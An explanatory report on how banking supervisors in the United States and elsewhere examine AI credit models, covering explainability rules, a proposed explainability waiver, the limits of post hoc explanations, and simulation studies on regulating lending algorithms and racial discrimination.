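Examiners began looking into AI without waiting for the comments. By June, banking regulators were asking about it during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). In September, the umbrella group of the state banking agencies published questions, document requests and risk tiers that state examiners may use. These agencies supervise about 79% of American banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). By October, federal and other banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

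Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, thinks examiners can manage without new rules. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that they already have some tools for making sure AI systems operate safely.

On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC now calls AI "super intelligence", after an executive order. Examiners are to consider mainly the consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people oversee it, and to give less weight to technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says that a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

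The framework uses both testing and explanation. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists explainability as one factor a bank may consider when it classifies a system's risk. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. An agent that handles 100,000 payments a day with 99.9% accuracy makes 100 mistakes a day, and the average does not show whether one of them was for $50 million. The OCC also recognises that opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the law, while a bank's legal duties stay the same. But Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. The framework gives examiners better questions to ask, but it does not specify what a bank must do if it has no good answer.

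### The case for putting outcomes first

Google, whose cloud business sells AI services to banks, wants two changes to supervision that would make those services easier to sell. In a paper on applying the model-risk guidance to AI, Google argues that AI models are dynamic, so extensive and continuing tests of outcomes should be "primary" in showing that they are fit for use, with explainability useful but secondary. It also wants regulators to make clear that using AI does not by itself put a model in the highest risk tier, a position close to the OCC's later emphasis on consequences.

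The argument has some force whoever makes it. If a bank retrains a model every month and a full review takes three months, the bank will have replaced each version before its review ends. Automated tests can check every new version before release.

But frequent changes cause even more trouble for tests that depend on real outcomes. By the time the two-year results of January's car-loan model arrive, the bank will have replaced it about 24 times. Google's argument is therefore stronger for card fraud, where a customer may report a false charge within days, than for lending.

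The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, told the White House's science and technology office that the principles of the existing guidance should apply to banks' use of AI (CBA, 2025), even though its members would benefit from lighter and clearer rules. It wanted regulators to clarify how the principles applied, and preferred targeted improvements to a complete overhaul.

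The main objection to relying on outcomes is that good results do not show that a model will work in new conditions. The Federal Reserve and OCC made this point in 2011, when they called validation an important check in good times, because risk estimates can become too optimistic and the data may not reflect stress. During the pandemic, for example, American unemployment rose above 14% in April 2020, but many borrowers kept up with their loans because the government sent them money and lenders let them postpone payments. A model built on loans from that period could give job loss little weight in predicting repayment. It would pass a backtest on other loans from the same period, then fail in a recession without such support.

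A validator could find this flaw without reading the model's decision trees. The validator should suspect it from the dates of the data, and sensitivity analysis could confirm it if changing an applicant from employed to unemployed raised the estimated risk only from 3.0% to 3.1%. A validator can do much of a conceptual review even when the model's inner workings are opaque, but has to know enough about lending to find that small change suspicious. Testing the model on an invented recession would still require that judgement, because there are no real repayments to compare with the forecasts.

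That judgement can also be wrong. A validator in 2019 who perfectly understood a traditional credit model would probably have wrongly expected 14% unemployment to cause a wave of defaults. The 2011 guidance suggested limiting a model's use and holding extra capital when validation could not remove uncertainty.

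## A proposal to allow poorly explained models if they perform better

In September 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues proposed that supervisors let a bank or insurer use a model that falls short of the usual standard of explanation if it performs clearly better than simpler models and the firm adds other safeguards. They call this an explainability waiver. Their views are not necessarily those of the BIS.

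### Rules that require explanation without naming it

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six sets of guidance on model risk, two from the United States and one each from Britain, Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. Few mention explainability, but firms would struggle to meet most of their requirements with a model nobody could explain. At a bank that uses the 10,000-tree credit score, for example, the directors need to understand the model well enough to challenge it. The developers have to write down its theory, assumptions and logic, and an independent validator has to judge whether these are sound. Full records of the data and code would not give any of them that understanding.

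Because the requirement is only implicit, a bank cannot tell whether a SHAP chart would satisfy it. Most of the guidance also doesn't distinguish between audiences, although a validator and a customer the bank has turned down need different explanations. If supervisors insisted on knowing exactly how a model reached each result, they would rule out deep neural networks, which have thousands or more interacting parameters.

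Supervisors also expect banks to rate their models by risk and to examine the riskiest most closely. A model's rating rises with its complexity and the importance of its use, and in Britain a model that is hard to explain counts as more complex. A bank that uses both a points score and an opaque model for mortgages therefore has to explain the opaque one more thoroughly. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that banks must give the fullest explanations for the models that are hardest to explain.

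Examiners have good reason to ask for an explanation, since explanations are most valuable when a mistake would be expensive and hard to spot. But if the bank cannot supply one, the examiner must either forbid the model or overlook the lack of an explanation, and most of the guidance gives little help with that choice.

### What supervisors outside the United States require

The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates has the strictest rule on models from vendors. Its 2022 standards require a bank to treat a vendor's model as unfit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it. Taken literally, this would exclude most commercial language models, because buyers may never learn what data the developers used to train them. Many British firms would also struggle to comply with such a rule, since few report deep knowledge of AI from outside suppliers.

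Japan's Financial Services Agency is more lenient. In its 2021 principles, it accepts that a bank may have to validate a vendor's model using the best information available. A bank in Tokyo might therefore use a credit score that a bank in Abu Dhabi would have to reject, even if the vendor had given both the same information.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, took a middle position in its supervisory statement SS1/23 of May 2023. It expects banks to understand a model's merits and limitations and to explain them to its users. Banks may use an opaque model, but its opacity can place it in a higher risk tier. The PRA defines explainability as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, which is closer to what the BIS paper calls interpretability.

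Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), had issued only a draft of its *Guideline E-23* when Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote. In that draft, OSFI expected validators to make sure that the people concerned with a model could understand it. The final version takes effect on 1 May 2027 for federally regulated banks, insurers and trust companies.

Firms had asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI added it throughout the model's life cycle. When a bank plans an AI model, it should consider how much explainability the use requires. Reviewers can then check whether the model reaches that level, and when the bank deploys it, staff pass explanations to the people who need them. The bank sets much of the standard itself and may vary it with the model's purpose, autonomy and effect on customers.

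On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued guidelines that cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). Firms are accountable under the guidelines for AI that third parties supply (CNA, 2026, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*). In its November 2025 draft, MAS expected firms to decide how much explainability each use of AI required, based on its risk. Firms might consider how far the final decision relied on AI and how much it affected customers, according to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *Singapore*. Another law firm, Bird & Bird, interpreted the draft to mean that credit decisions and insurance underwriting would face stricter standards (*Singapore*).

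### Five limits of post hoc explanations

A bank might try to meet these standards with post hoc explanations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limits of such techniques, beginning with inaccuracy. When common versions of SHAP leave out an input, they fill the gap with values from other applicants. The explanation can then depend partly on how the model scores impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with a 30-year credit history.

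Small differences between applicants can also produce very different explanations. LIME, another common technique, slightly alters an applicant's details, runs the model on the altered versions and fits a simple model to the results. A lender using it might give two people whose incomes differ by £100 almost the same score, but tell one that the main reason was debt and the other that it was the age of the account.

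An explanation may also not hold beyond the cases the bank examined. A chart might correctly show that higher income lowers the estimated risk for most applicants, while the model gives income hardly any weight for the self-employed.

There is also no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct or complete. A bank can compare a forecast of default with what the borrower did, but nothing that happens later shows whether the model based its score on income or account age. If two explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, give different answers, the bank cannot use repayment records to determine which is right. Supervisors can therefore use outcome testing to check a model's forecasts, but not the explanations of them.

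Finally, a wrong explanation can look plausible, and it may be deliberate. If a model uses postcode partly as a stand-in for race, a lender could choose an explanation technique that plays down postcode and emphasises income. The lender has most reason to do this when a customer or supervisor is likely to challenge the decision.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think supervisors may need to require several explanation techniques for complex models. This would make it harder for a firm to present only the explanation that suits it, but someone would still have to decide which technique to trust when the results disagree.

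### The terms of the waiver

As a first step, supervisors could ask firms to avoid needless complexity. Developers who prefer an opaque model would have to justify the choice, for example by showing how much better it performs than simpler models across scenarios with very different inputs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a paper in which OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, took the view that complex models do not always predict more accurately than interpretable ones.

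An opaque model could get a waiver if it performed "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models and fell short of the explainability standard by only a limited amount. The supervisor would also consider how risky the model's use was. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues do not specify how large the gain must be or how large the shortfall can be.

In return, the firm might have to test the model's stability often, sometimes using outside testers, and monitor whether its outputs stay consistent as conditions vary. Running the same case repeatedly is useful for testing a language model, because it may answer the same question differently each time. The 10,000-tree score always gives the same applicant the same result, so testers have to change the applicant's details slightly instead. Neither test shows that the results are right, since a model that always underestimates the risk of self-employed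 borrowers could pass both.

The firm could also install circuit breakers, which stop a model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions. A lender that normally approves 60% of applicants might set one to stop the model if the approval rate reaches 75%. This could catch a broken data feed that adds a zero to every income, but it would miss a model that approves the wrong people at the usual 60% rate.

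For uses that could seriously harm the firm or its customers, supervisors could require banks to be ready to withdraw a model as soon as they find a serious flaw. However, withdrawing a model does not undo the loans already made with it. A lender that makes 5,000 loans a month with the model will have made 60,000 if the flaw takes a year to show up in defaults, or 15,000 if missed payments reveal it after three months. The lender also needs something to switch to, and OSFI advises firms to keep retired models for a set period as a benchmark or fallback.

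The lack of explanation directly weakens human oversight, another of the safeguards. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules. A loan officer can overrule a score but, without knowing the reasons for it, will have trouble telling a mistake from a pattern that only the model has detected. The bank can at least check later whether the officers' decisions turned out better than the model's.

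### Measuring the gap and the gain

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues do not explain how a supervisor would know that the explainability gap is limited. They acknowledge that explainability is a matter of degree, that the acceptable threshold depends on who is asking, and that there is no agreed measure of whether an explanation is complete.

One possible measure is how often a simple model reproduces the opaque model's decisions. Suppose a points score gives the same answer as the opaque model for 9,500 of 10,000 applicants. Any advantage that the opaque model's decisions have over the points score's must come from the other 500, which the points score fails to explain. If the points score matched every decision, the bank could use it instead and would not need a waiver.

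SHAP avoids this problem because it analyses the opaque model itself, but it also gives no usable measure of the gap. The shares it assigns to the inputs always add up to the full difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction, even when those shares are misleading. A better check would be to plant faults. For example, the bank could train a copy of the model to rely heavily on postcode, then see whether analysts who do not know this can detect it with their explanation technique. If they found 19 of 20 planted faults, the supervisor would have some reason to call the gap limited, at least for faults of those kinds.

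The performance gain is easier to measure in ordinary times, given enough loans. Suppose a lender randomly assigns applicants to two models and makes 10,000 loans using each. Under the old model 300 borrowers default, and under the new one 270 do. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 30 about one time in five, so this gap is not clear evidence that the new model is better. With 100,000 loans each and the same default rates, the gap would be 300, which chance would almost never produce.

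If each loan is for £10,000 and the lender loses half of it in a default, 300 fewer defaults save £1.5 million on £1 billion of lending. A supervisor might reasonably decide that this is too little to compensate for poor explanations, and refuse the waiver.

A downturn is the hardest case to test, because a larger sample of loans from the same good years does not help. The bank can instead train the model on data up to 2007 and test it on the defaults of 2008 and 2009. This is worth doing, but the bank may lack older records for some of the inputs that give the new model its advantage, such as detailed data on customers' spending. Developers who know what happened in 2008 may also choose a design that suits that crisis but fails in a different one.

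Before a downturn, a bank can therefore show that its model would have done better in a past or hypothetical downturn, but not that it will do better in the next one. A waiver for a lending model would be safer if it expired after a few years or covered only part of the loan book. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention limits on exposures only for models that calculate regulatory obligations such as capital requirements, but the same reasoning applies to lending.

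### Models that set a bank's own capital

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has already used machine learning, which can be opaque, to calculate its capital for credit risk. Such models can conflict with existing rules. Dutch authorities have pointed out that the rules require "plausible and intuitive" results, but AI sometimes produces unintuitive estimates that turn out to be more accurate.

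Supervisors could ban these models, but banks would then have less reason to develop ones that might improve their risk management. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest two compromises. One is to allow opaque models only for certain types of risk and exposure. Suppose a bank needs £1 billion of capital and uses an AI model only for loans that account for £100 million of it. If the model understates that £100 million by half, the bank is £50 million short, or 5% of the total.

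The other is a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement below that set by the regulators' standard formula. The formula multiplies each loan by a risk weight, and the bank must hold capital of at least 8% of the result. For £1 billion of company loans with a weight of 100%, that is £80 million. If the bank's AI model halves the weight, the requirement falls to £40 million. Basel III, the current international standard, sets the floor at 72.5% of the formula's result once fully phased in. Applied to these loans alone, it would raise the requirement to £58 million. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues do not propose a figure for AI models, but a floor of 85%, for example, would raise it to £68 million.

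The Basel III floor applies to the bank's total, so a very low estimate for one group of loans may have no effect on the floor calculation if the bank's other estimates are high. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would apply the stricter floor to the AI model's risk weights, which would prevent this.

A floor limits the damage from a bad model even if nobody understands the model, so it suits a supervisor who cannot examine how the model works. But it works only if the standard formula is roughly right. A formula based on credit ratings would have treated UBS's AAA-rated slices of subprime debt as low-risk in 2007, and a floor at 85% of that formula's requirement would also have been too low. A high floor also reduces the reward for building a good model. In the example, the largest possible saving falls from £22 million to £12 million, and some banks may decide, as several have for trading risk,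 that their own model is not worth the trouble.

### Rules issued since the proposal

Three of the six texts that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed, the Canadian draft and the two American documents, are no longer current.

Under the Canadian guideline, a bank may approve a model despite known weaknesses of any kind, including poor explainability, if it has safeguards that compensate for them or if the people responsible for the model justify its use. The American revision of April 2026 also gives banks more room to use models that are hard to explain. Neither country requires an opaque model to outperform a simpler one before a bank can use it. The waiver would require this, so it would be stricter on that point than either country's rules, even though it looks like a concession to banks.

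Singapore's draft included safeguards similar to the waiver's. Firms would have needed early warning triggers and the ability to switch systems off, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth*. MAS is introducing its final guidelines in stages, and its controls over an AI system's life cycle, which included explainability in the draft, apply from 7 October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Canada's guideline does not take effect until May 2027 either, so supervisors in the two countries have yet to see how well such safeguards make up for a missing explanation.

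## Two simulations of how to regulate lending algorithms

A supervisor who accepts a partly explained model still has to decide what the explanation should cover. Two American studies address this problem with simulated lenders. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, ask which few facts a regulator should demand about a complex credit model. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, argues that regulators should examine the prices a model produces instead of controlling the data that go into it.

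### A regulator who sees only a summary

Blattner and colleagues describe regulation as a game between a lender and a regulator with different aims. The lender wants accurate predictions of who will repay. The regulator may also want smaller differences between racial groups, or a model that works in a recession. But the regulator sees only a short summary of the model, because the full model has too many parts to take in or contains trade secrets.

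The summary is a linear regression that finds the weights on a few chosen variables that best reproduce the model's scores for many applicants. Anyone who can run the model on enough applicants can calculate it without looking inside the model, so the summary is a kind of post hoc explanation. The regulator first sets the weights the summary must have. The lender then picks the model it likes best among those that meet this condition.

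To solve the game, Blattner and colleagues assume that the lender wants the smallest average squared error, and that the regulator knows as much about borrowers as the lender does. Their first proposition gives the model that the lender will choose:

$$\hat f(x)=x_S'\beta^P+r^A(x),\qquad r^A(x)=f^A(x)-x_S'\beta^A$$

Here $x$ is everything the lender knows about an applicant, and $x_S$ is the few variables in the summary. The regulator demands the weights $\beta^P$. Left alone, the lender would choose the model $f^A$, whose summary has the weights $\beta^A$. The remainder $r^A$ is the part of that model that the summary leaves out.

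The lender follows the regulator's instructions on the variables in the summary and makes its own choices about everything else. The remainder is uncorrelated with the summary variables, so the lender's squared error splits into two separate parts, one for the summary variables and one for the remainder. New weights change the first part and give the lender no reason to change the second.

### The home-equity example

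Blattner and colleagues illustrate this with a lender that knows whether each applicant has defaulted before and whether they have a home-equity line of credit, which lets a homeowner borrow against the value of a house. Applicants with a credit line are more likely than others to repay in good times but less likely to in bad times. The lender cares about the average over good and bad times, while the regulator cares about the bad times.

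Suppose 90% of applicants would repay in good times and 70% in bad times, and the lender puts the chance of bad times at 20%. Half the applicants have defaulted before, which lowers their chance of repaying by 10 percentage points in good or bad times. A credit line, which 30% of applicants have, raises the chance by 5 points in good times and lowers it by 10 in bad times. The lender therefore counts it as a small advantage, worth 2 points on average.

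If the regulator's summary covers only past default, the regulator can control the general level of the scores and the penalty for past default. The table gives the resulting scores for applicants who have never defaulted.

| Score, as a chance of repaying | With a credit line | Without one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's free choice | 92.4% | 90.4% | 91% |
| What the regulator wants | 68% | 78% | 75% |
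| Lender's choice under a summary of past default | 76.4% | 74.4% | 75% |
| Lender's choice under a summary of credit lines | 68% | 78% | 75% |

Under the summary of past default, the average matches what the regulator asked for, but the lender still counts a credit line in an applicant's favor. If the lender approves everyone with a score of at least 75%, it lends to the people with credit lines and refuses the others, which is the reverse of what the regulator wants. Under the summary of credit lines, the regulator controls the only variable the two disagree about, and the lender is free to decide how much past default matters.

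### When to ban complex models

A regulator could avoid the problem by allowing only simple models that it can read in full. Blattner and colleagues work out when this is better. Let $f^P$ be the model that the regulator would choose, and $x_T$ the variables allowed in a simple model. A complex model with a summary is better for the regulator if

$$\min_{\beta}E\big[(f^A(x)-f^P(x)-x_S'\beta)^2\big]<\min_{\beta}E\big[(f^P(x)-x_T'\beta)^2\big]$$

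The left side measures how much of the disagreement between lender and regulator the summary misses, and the right side measures how much accuracy a simple model loses by the regulator's standard. A ban is therefore best when the disagreement is large and hard to describe, or when a simple model is almost as accurate.

In the home-equity example, a ban would work better than the summary of past default. A simple model that used only past default would give everyone in the table 75%, which is 7 points too high for people with a credit line and 3 points too low for the others. Under the summary of past default, the errors are 8.4 and 3.6 points. The summary of credit lines works better than either, because it leaves no disagreement.

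A regulator who doesn't know what to look for might ask for the summary that best describes the model's overall behaviour, which is what standard tools such as SHAP aim to provide. In the example, that summary would cover past default, because it affects the scores most. Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator does better with a summary that targets the conflict of interest, using the variables that best explain where the two sides' preferred models differ. If the conflict is about race, these are the variables that best predict an applicant's race, even if they do little to predict repayment.

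If the lender's data include race itself, the targeted summary reduces to each group's average score. The regulator then only needs to compare the averages, which is outcome testing.

Neither a ban nor a summary is needed when the regulator and the lender differ only in which borrowers they focus on. For example, the regulator may worry most about rural borrowers while the lender has mostly urban ones. If both want the correct risk for every individual, and the lender has enough data on rural borrowers to estimate their risk well, a flexible model can give each applicant the right score regardless of the mix of applicants. A simple model has to compromise between the groups, so banning flexible models would create a conflict between the regulator and the lender.

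### The test on credit records

Blattner and colleagues then simulated the game with the records of about 300,000 Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. They used 80% of the records to build the models and the rest to test them. The lender's complex model used boosted trees, the same general method as FICO's 10,000-tree score, to predict from 518 variables whether a borrower would default within two years. The lender approved everyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85%.

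In the first experiment, the regulator wanted smaller gaps between the white majority and racial or ethnic minorities, who made up about a fifth of the sample. The researchers had to infer minority status from names and addresses. Each summary covered five variables, and the simple models also used five.

| Model | Gap in approval rates (points) | Gap in average scores (points) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
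| Lender's complex model, no rules | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.093 |
| Complex model, general summary | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Complex model, targeted summary | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.103 |
| Simple model, lender's choice | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.110 |
| Simple model, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.114 |

With no rules, the lender approved majority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often. The general summary cut this gap to 0.9 points, and the targeted summary almost to zero. Blattner and colleagues write in their introduction that a simple model reduces the gap by only 1.0 point, but in their results the gap falls much further, to 1.8 or 1.0 points.

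The general summary mostly covered signs of past trouble, such as the share of a borrower's accounts that had ever been overdue. The targeted summary included more signs of access to credit, such as the average limit on the borrower's cards. Signs of access help to distinguish the groups because minorities have historically had less access to ordinary credit.

The result for approvals is impressive, but it depends on the 85% cutoff. Under the targeted summary, minority borrowers still scored 4.0 points lower on average than majority borrowers, so they would still pay more on average if the lender also used the scores to set interest rates. The gap in average scores was only slightly smaller than under the general summary, and the regulator's simple model produced a smaller gap than either.

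A forecast that gave every borrower the same average risk would have a squared error of about 0.130. The lender's unrestricted model reduces this by 28%, the model under the targeted summary by 21%, and the two simple models by 15% and 12%. The complex model is therefore still more accurate than the simple ones, even under the rules. But a commercial credit score, used alone, also reduces the error by 21%. By this measure, the targeted summary eliminated all the accuracy the lender had gained over a score it could have bought, though Blattner and colleagues don't report the racial gap that the commercial score would produce.

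It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from complexity. A linear regression on all 518 variables had an error of 0.096, close to the boosted trees' 0.093, though it only adds up its variables, like the old points table. Most of the difference between the experiment's 518-variable and five-variable models seems to come from the number of variables. A regulator could probably get much of the benefit by allowing additive models with many variables.

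### The test on an invented recession

In the second experiment, the regulator cared only about how the model performed in a recession, while the lender gave the recession a weight of 20%. Blattner and colleagues had no records of how these borrowers repaid in a recession, so they added 50,000 people whom lenders had recently refused a credit card and assumed that all of them would repay in good times and default in a recession.

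The summaries helped less here. Of the people who would default in the recession, the unrestricted complex model approved 64.8%. The general summary reduced this to 64.0% and the targeted one to 63.5%, while the regulator's own complex model would have approved 62.1%. The targeted summary closed about half the gap between the lender's choice and the regulator's. Both simple models did worse, approving nearly 68%.

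Blattner and colleagues conclude that the lender and the regulator would both prefer a complex model under a summary to a simple one. Their figures support this for the regulator, and for the lender if the alternative is the simple model that the regulator would choose. But if the lender could choose its own simple model, the average error, using the lender's weights on good and bad times, would be 0.123, compared with 0.131 for the complex model under the targeted summary. A lender might therefore prefer to keep its model simple if that let it avoid the regulator's conditions.

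The recession result also depends heavily on the assumption about refused applicants. Real recessions hurt some people lenders had considered safe, such as well-paid employees of a firm that closes. If the next recession hurts different people than the simulated one does, a summary designed around the simulation may cover the wrong variables.

### What the regulator has to know

Blattner and colleagues provide good evidence that a little knowledge about the right part of a model can be more useful than a broad description of it. They do not show that a regulator can do without such knowledge, because their regulator sets conditions on how the model uses certain variables before the lender makes any loans, rather than waiting to see who repays.

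They also consider a regulator who fines lenders for bad results instead. These fines come late, and the regulator often can't tell a bad decision from bad luck by results alone. If a lender's default rate rises from 4% to 6% in a year, the lender may have loosened its standards, or a large local employer may have closed. A lender that fears a fine for bad luck may also refuse people who would have repaid. Blattner and colleagues would therefore combine fines with conditions on the summary.

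Their regulator is unusually well informed, though. It builds its own complex model from the same data as the lender to work out which weights to demand, and it knows exactly how its aims differ from the lender's. A real supervisor may have neither the data nor the staff for this. The most dangerous fault in a model may be one that nobody has thought of. A targeted summary would probably not have helped with UBS's mortgage securities before 2007, which its supervisors also thought were safe.

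The simulated lender also aims to make every score accurate, whereas a real lender's profit depends largely on whom it approves. Suppose the regulator requires higher scores, on average, for people with low credit limits. A lender with a cutoff of 85% could comply by raising some of their scores from 40% to 60% and still refuse them all. A supervisor would need to check approval rates as well as the summary to catch this.

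### Removing race from the data

Lenders accused of discrimination often reply that their models do not use the trait in question. In 2019, after a complaint that a man's Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, the card's issuer, Goldman Sachs, said that its algorithms did not have data on customers' gender. Gillis, a law professor at Columbia, argues that this is a poor defence because a model can often infer a missing trait from the rest of the data.

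To demonstrate this, Gillis built a simulated lender from mortgage applications that the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had collected, with more than 40 variables for each applicant. Gillis trained the lender on 2,000 applications and then used it to predict the risk of default for 2,000 others, mostly with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Riskier applicants would pay a higher interest rate.

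The applications did not show who later defaulted, so Gillis simulated the defaults by fitting a model to the lenders' refusals and scaling the refusal rates down to match public figures on default. If the lenders refused some minority applicants because of prejudice, that prejudice appears in the simulation as a higher risk of default. The racial gaps in Gillis's results therefore cannot show how large the gaps would be among real borrowers.

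Some of the results don't depend on the simulated defaults. Gillis removed age from the data and tried to predict from the remaining variables whether an applicant was older or younger than the local median. Given one older and one younger applicant, the predictions would correctly identify the older one about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For marital status, the figure was 90%. American law restricts lenders' use of both traits, but a model can infer them from ordinary mortgage data, and lenders today often have far more detailed data.

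Removing a trait can even widen the gap between groups. Gillis shows this with a hypothetical example about college attendance, illustrated here with simple numbers. Suppose there are 100 white and 100 minority applicants. In each group, half have high ability and a 2% risk of default, and half have low ability and an 8% risk, so the average risk is 5% in both. Only high-ability applicants went to college, and because colleges discriminated, 40 of the 50 in the white group went but only 20 of the 50 in the minority group did.

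A lender that knows who went to college, but not anyone's ability or race, will predict a risk of 2% for those who went and about 6.3% for everyone else. Its predictions will average 4.6% for white applicants and 5.4% for minority applicants, though the true average is 5% for both. If the lender also knows applicants' race, it can account for the many able minority applicants who never went to college. Among applicants who did not go, it will then predict 5.8% for minority applicants and 7% for white applicants, and its predictions for each group as a whole will average 5%. Gillis does not claim that including race always narrows the gap, and doubts that lenders could legally use it this way.

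### Removing stand-ins for race

A lender could also remove proxies for race, such as postcode. Gillis removed race and the ten variables most closely correlated with it. The gap between the median predicted risks of white and minority borrowers shrank but did not disappear. Part of the reduction came from using fewer variables, since a model with less information about borrowers gives them more similar scores.

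In Gillis's data, the ordinary mortgage variables together predicted whether a borrower was Black better than postcodes did, according to the chart of the results. (The two accuracy figures in the text are in the opposite order, but they seem to have been swapped.) A regulator who banned postcodes as an obvious proxy for race might therefore leave the lender with better information about race than the ban removed.

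The strictest approach would let lenders use only variables a regulator had approved, such as income and existing debt. In the simulation this made predictions less accurate. It could also hurt some of the people it is meant to protect. About 11% of American adults have no credit record, and another 8% have too little for a standard score. Lenders can assess some of them using other information, such as rent payments, but only if the rules allow it.

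A simulation can refute the general claim that a model without race in its data cannot discriminate by race, because one counterexample is enough, even an invented one. A simulation is much weaker evidence that removing proxies would fail in practice. That depends on how much of the gap would remain, which Gillis's simulated defaults can't establish.

### Testing prices before anyone gets a loan

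Gillis's alternative is an outcome test in three stages. First, the lender chooses its data and algorithm and settles on a pricing rule. Second, the regulator runs the rule on a set of hypothetical borrowers and records the price each would pay. Third, the regulator compares the prices between groups and decides whether the differences amount to discrimination.

A regulator can test an automated lender's pricing rule before the first customer applies, because the rule already exists. When loan officers set prices case by case, a regulator could only study the loans they had already made. A regulator can also now run two lenders' rules on the same borrowers, so that any differences in the results come from the rules. Gillis suggests keeping the set of borrowers secret, since a lender that knew who was in it could adjust its prices for them.

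Gillis does not set a limit on the gap, because people disagree about what counts as discrimination. The test would instead help show whether the rule gives similar borrowers similar prices, and whether it widens or narrows the gap compared with a baseline, such as the lender's previous method. The online lender Upstart made the second kind of comparison for federal regulators.

The first question, whether the rule treats similar people alike, cannot be answered from prices alone. Suppose minority borrowers would pay an average interest rate of 6.6% and white borrowers 6.0%. Among borrowers with the same income and debts, the gap is 0.3 percentage points, and among those who also have the same credit score, it is zero. The answer then depends on whether a credit score is a fair way to distinguish borrowers. Someone has to judge what the score measures and whether it does so equally well for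 both groups, so the argument about inputs comes up again in the third stage of the outcome test.

The second question avoids this problem, but a new model that improves on the old method may still be discriminatory. For example, it might reduce the gap from 0.8 points to 0.6. A lender whose old method was very unfair would also find the test easy to pass.

The test is a sound way to measure gaps and requires no understanding of the model. But a lender that has to reduce the gap also needs to know what causes it. The targeted summary of Blattner and colleagues is more useful for that, since it identifies a few variables that the lender can reweight without removing.

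### The input test

Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Nancy Wallace and Richard Stanton prefer to test each variable before the lender uses it. In their "input accountability test", as Gillis describes it, the lender splits a variable into a part that helps to predict repayment and a part that does not. If the second part is correlated with race or another protected trait, the lender must drop the variable.

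Suppose a lender wants to use the make of an applicant's phone. Among applicants who are equally likely to repay, 60% of minority applicants and 45% of white applicants have a cheap phone. The phone then carries information about race unrelated to repayment, so it fails the test. If the shares were equal among people with the same chance of repaying, the lender could use the phone even if more minority applicants had cheap ones overall.

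The reasoning is attractive because it separates fair reasons for charging more from unfair ones, which comparing average prices does not. An outcome test can also miss unfairness that cancels out. If a model adds 0.3 points to many minority borrowers' interest rates because of their phones and subtracts 0.3 points because of their rent records, average rates for minority and other borrowers may be equal, but a minority borrower with a cheap phone and no rent record still pays more for an irrelevant reason.

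Gillis objects that the test is too strict. Even traditional variables might fail it, and lenders might then have to charge everyone almost the same rate. The test also needs a reliable explanation of why people repay. In an earlier paper, Bartlett and colleagues proposed one based on debt, the cost of borrowing, income, wealth and living expenses. But lenders rarely observe wealth directly, and Gillis points to other possible influences, such as concern for reputation. If the explanation omits a factor that matters more for minority borrowers, the test could exclude information that would have helped them.

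Another problem is that the test examines variables one at a time, while a model combines them. Even if each of 518 variables reveals too little about race to fail the test, together they might identify it quite well. The problem gets worse as lenders collect more data.

Still, Gillis's simulation did not try the input test. Gillis removed the ten variables most correlated with race, whether or not the correlation was related to repayment. Bartlett and colleagues would look only at the part of each variable that does not predict repayment, so they might have kept some of those ten and removed others. A fair comparison would apply both tests to the same loans, with real repayment records.

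The two tests detect different faults, and a regulator could use both. An outcome test would show that a combination of harmless-looking variables had produced a large gap. An input test might then show that there was no good reason to include one of them in the model.

### American law since 2025

For almost fifty years, federal rules gave regulators a legal basis for comparing outcomes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and certain other traits. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), the regulation that implements the Act had referred since 1977 to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. A lender could therefore break the law without meaning to discriminate, unless it had a good business reason for its lending rule.

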